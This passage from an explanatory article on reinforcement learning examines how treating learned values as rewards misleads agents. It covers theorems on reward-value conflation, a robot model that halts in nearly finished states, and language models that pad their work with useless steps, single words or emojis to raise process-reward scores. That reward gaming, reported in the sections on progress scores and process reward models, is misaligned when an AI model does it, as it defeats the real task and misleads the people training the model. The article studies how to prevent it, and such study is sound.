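| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.89 | 19.83 | 18.88 |
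| Average from always moving | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 2.10 |
| Average from staying at the instrumental goal | −1 | 0.78 | 1.66 | 16.76 |

The agent does best by always moving when β = 0.1, but when β = 0.15 it does best by staying at the instrumental goal, where its true reward is −1 per step. The switch happens at about β = 0.126. The terminal goal still has by far the largest reward at that point, but the agent can spend at most one step in 17 there, so a small reward it can collect at every step is worth more.

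Their Theorem 1 generalises this. For any fixed degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximises r̂ averages −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, conflation of about 0.2 per cent is enough. The harm depends on the environment, however. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, conflation of 10 per cent does no damage.

### How value gets into a learned reward

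The standard method for learning rewards from people's choices between pairs of short clips assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and usually choose the clip with the larger total. But people may also consider what is likely to happen after each clip ends, just as a car buyer considers how well each car will age.

Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the rewards in the clip to the value of its final state. Suppose the person compares two one-step clips that both start at the instrumental goal. In one the agent stays there, and in the other it moves on to the terminal goal. Because the starting state is the same, the choice depends on the difference in value between the final states, which is 2.12. Under the model, the person prefers moving on about 89 per cent of the time.

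The standard method treats that percentage as a difference in reward, so it estimates that the terminal goal's reward is 2.12 higher than the instrumental goal's, when the true difference is 21. Theorem 2 shows that if the one-step comparisons link all the states and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals V plus a constant throughout the environment.

The requirement for unlimited data is hard to meet. The person would choose the common state over the instrumental goal only about once in 19 million comparisons, so a real dataset would show that the instrumental goal is much better, but not by how much.

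When the learned reward equals V plus a constant, the paper's Theorem 3 shows that the agent stays at the instrumental goal for nearly any M that makes the terminal goal worth pursuing. At ε = 1/15, M only has to exceed about 1.08. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the method would learn a mixture of reward and value instead.

Some experiments support the model of human choice. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that people's feedback often reflects how good an action is compared with the best one, rather than its immediate reward. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, agents played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

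### Which environments make the mistake costly?

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

The game has both properties, because finishing the level ends the game and the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely. The delivery robot's building also has both if the robot can wait in the storeroom.

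If the agent in the three-state example could stay at the terminal goal, mistaking value for reward would do no harm. That state would have both the highest reward and the highest value, so it would rank first in every mixture of the two.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. If the AI's reward function treats the first short success as an end in itself, the AI might keep repeating that exercise, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. Marklund and colleagues add that their theorem covers only the three-state environment, and that learned rewards in real settings are unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V.

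### From a learned reward to someone reading a critic

These results concern reward functions that engineers learn from people and then use to train an agent. Misreading a critic does not by itself change what any agent does. The same failure occurs only if the reader treats the critic's values at least partly as rewards and someone trains or plans with those rewards over a long period. The critic must also have learned roughly the values of a good policy, in an environment with both of the properties above.

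Discounting future rewards, as an ordinary critic does, makes little difference. With γ = 0.99, an accurate critic for the example would give the three states values of 109.7, 126.3 and 128.6. If engineers used these values as rewards, an agent would receive 126.3 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and about 111.8 per step by going round the loop.

The agent makes the right choice when it treats the same numbers as values. At the instrumental goal, staying leads to a state worth 126.3 and moving leads to one worth 128.6, so the agent moves. Someone who knows the dynamics and the discount rate can also recover the instrumental goal's reward, which is 126.3 − 0.99 × 128.6 ≈ −1.

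The stored values are also safe to use as a shaping potential, since potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Marklund and colleagues mention another safe choice, using the optimal advantage as the reward, which Knox and colleagues studied in 2024. The best action then gets a reward of 0, and every other action gets less. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal would give a reward of −2.12 per step. However, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

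### Scores for progress

Engineers who train robots and language models face the same choice when they use a score for partial progress. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model to estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot has completed. An obvious reward is the increase in this score, Φ(s') − Φ(s). But with discounting, the total along a run is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …).

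The robot in effect receives a reward of (1 − γ)Φ at every step, so it benefits from staying in states with high scores. Tan and colleagues argue that this favours staying in a safe, nearly finished state over a risky attempt to finish. Multiplying Φ(s') by γ turns the reward into potential shaping and removes the problem. Their full method averaged 85.0 per cent success on three real-world tasks. Without the correct shaping, success fell to 41.3 per cent, and the robots tended to stop in states that were merely good enough.

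In language-model training, what is called a "reward" can actually be a value. A process reward model scores each step of a language model's work. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains one to predict the chance of eventual success after an action, which is an action value. Other process reward models estimate whether the steps so far are correct. These scores are not exactly values, but summing them over all steps causes a similar problem, because the language model can raise its total by adding steps.

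Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, in a model learning to solve mathematics problems. The model produced many short, useless steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and solved fewer problems than a model rewarded only for correct answers. One of their remedies is to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which keeps the total reward bounded however many steps the model adds.

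*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model learned to write only thinking steps without solving the problem. To prevent this, the paper sets each step's value to the lowest score from that step onwards, so extra steps cannot raise that value.

### When the environment changes

Engineers who distinguish rewards from values can still choose the wrong reward from among those that fit the learned value function. This mistake may do no harm until the environment changes.

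Skalse and colleagues prove that even if we know the value of every action in every state of the old environment, an action's average reward could be any number once the probabilities of its outcomes change.

The proof solves two equations for each action. Take the earlier example of an action that leads to the storeroom or the dock with equal chances and has an average reward of 0. Let x be the reward for arriving in the storeroom and y the reward for arriving at the dock. If the chance of reaching the storeroom rises to 60 per cent, and we want the new average to be L, we need

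0.5x + 0.5y = 0 and 0.6x + 0.4y = L.

The solution is x = 5L and y = −5L. A solution always exists, because two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other.

The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it is less alarming for small changes. If the chance of reaching the storeroom rises only to 51 per cent, x has to be 50L. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, that change can move the action's average reward by at most 0.2.

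The theorem does not apply if rewards depend only on the state and action. But engineers who infer such rewards from behaviour can still get a misleading result, because potential shaping remains possible. Suppose the hallway's left exit leads to the dock and its right exit leads to the storeroom. With the shaping potential from an earlier section, the engineers might infer rewards of 3.4 for the left exit and 1.6 for the right, and values of 4 at the dock and 5 in the storeroom. After discounting, the left exit is worth 7 and the right 6.1, so the robot correctly goes left.

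Suppose a renovation swaps the two destinations. Under the inferred rewards, the left exit is worth 3.4 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.9 and the right exit is worth 1.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.2. The robot still goes left and takes the detour, because the left exit keeps the larger inferred reward it had when it led to the dock.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewards inferred from an expert in one environment transfer only to environments with sufficiently similar dynamics. Demonstrations from a second, sufficiently different environment can remove the ambiguity about the reward, but collecting them takes a lot of resources. The paper therefore develops algorithms that choose which available environments to observe the expert in, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

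### When the ambiguity does no harm

Many uses of a critic don't require knowing which rewards produced its values. If the robot keeps its policy and nothing in the building changes, the hallway's value of 8.1 correctly predicts the discounted total of future rewards, whichever rooms give them. An actor can also learn from a critic's errors without any record of which rewards produced each value. Someone who only wants to reproduce the robot's behaviour can copy its policy and ignore the rewards.

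Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study also pass their test for harmless ambiguity, described earlier, for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. An exception is a perfect ranking of behaviours in an environment with random outcomes. A ranking that puts the dock above the storeroom, and the storeroom above a breakdown, does not determine whether a robot should accept a 10 per cent risk of a breakdown to reach the dock.

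A critic's state values also fail this test, as the example of the storeroom's two doors showed.

Even data that pass the test can cause problems if training does not find the best policy. For example, two candidate rewards might rank the same exit best out of three but differ on which is second best. A robot that ends up taking the second-best exit will behave differently depending on which reward it was trained on. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

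### Do learned agents have means and ends?

Some alignment writers doubt that there is a sharp line between means and ends in a learned agent. One argument for this doubt is an analogy between goals and genes. Plants rarely lose the genes for chlorophyll because those genes came early and many other genes have evolved to work with them, so replacing them would now break too much. Evolution does not favour chlorophyll for its own sake, even though calling the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and the others "instrumental" would correctly predict that other genes tend to change in ways that help to pass the chlorophyll genes on.

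On this view, people start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them. Some strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. We could then describe a person's goals by how much they influence each other and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal.

The formal definitions divide value differently. The LessWrong forum page *terminal vs instrumental* describes terminal value as usually local to a single event, while instrumental value depends on what the event leads to. The Bellman equation divides value the same way. Given a reward function, a policy and an environment, the division is exact, whether or not the agent represents it internally.

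Whether something is a means or an end depends on the choice of reward function. Marklund and colleagues mention research on evolved rewards, which explains why animals seem to have built-in desires for food and play that serve reproduction only indirectly. Food is a means if we measure its worth by reproduction, but an end if we use the animal's own reward signal. Much of the disagreement about genes disappears if we say which measure we are using.

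When a means stops being useful, a critic that stores its values in a table and keeps learning lowers its estimate of that means, even if it was useful for a long time. This contradicts the comparison with genes, which also predicts that means will persist after they stop being useful. Suppose the engineers remove the dock's reward and the robot keeps making the trip from the storeroom to the dock, with a step size of ½. The storeroom's estimate stays at 9 after the first run, falls to 6.75, 4.5 and 2.8 over the next three, and eventually approaches 0.

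The comparison fits better when learning stops, when the robot no longer visits the rooms where it could correct its estimates, or when a neural network's shared weights make it hard to change one value without changing others. How often this happens in large trained agents is an empirical question. Humans sometimes come to love an activity they began for another reason, but many work for years at jobs they never grow to love. Someone who eats spinach only for its health benefits may also stop if they learn it has none.

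We have a stronger reason for doubt when we know an agent only by its behaviour. Potential shaping can move reward from the dock to the steps that lead there without changing any of the robot's choices, so we cannot tell from those choices which rewards are the real ends.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, go further and ask whether a mind needs a terminal goal at all. They start with people in a restaurant, who can avoid interfering with one another's subgoals whatever their terminal goals are. They then suggest that a mind's top-level goals might be the same kind of thing as its subgoals.

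If an accurate critic has any positive values, its values cannot all be instrumental, because the state with the highest value must give a positive reward, as an earlier section showed. This does not refute Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, which concerns how a mind organises its plans, but we cannot describe such a mind as an accurate critic with positive values and no rewards.
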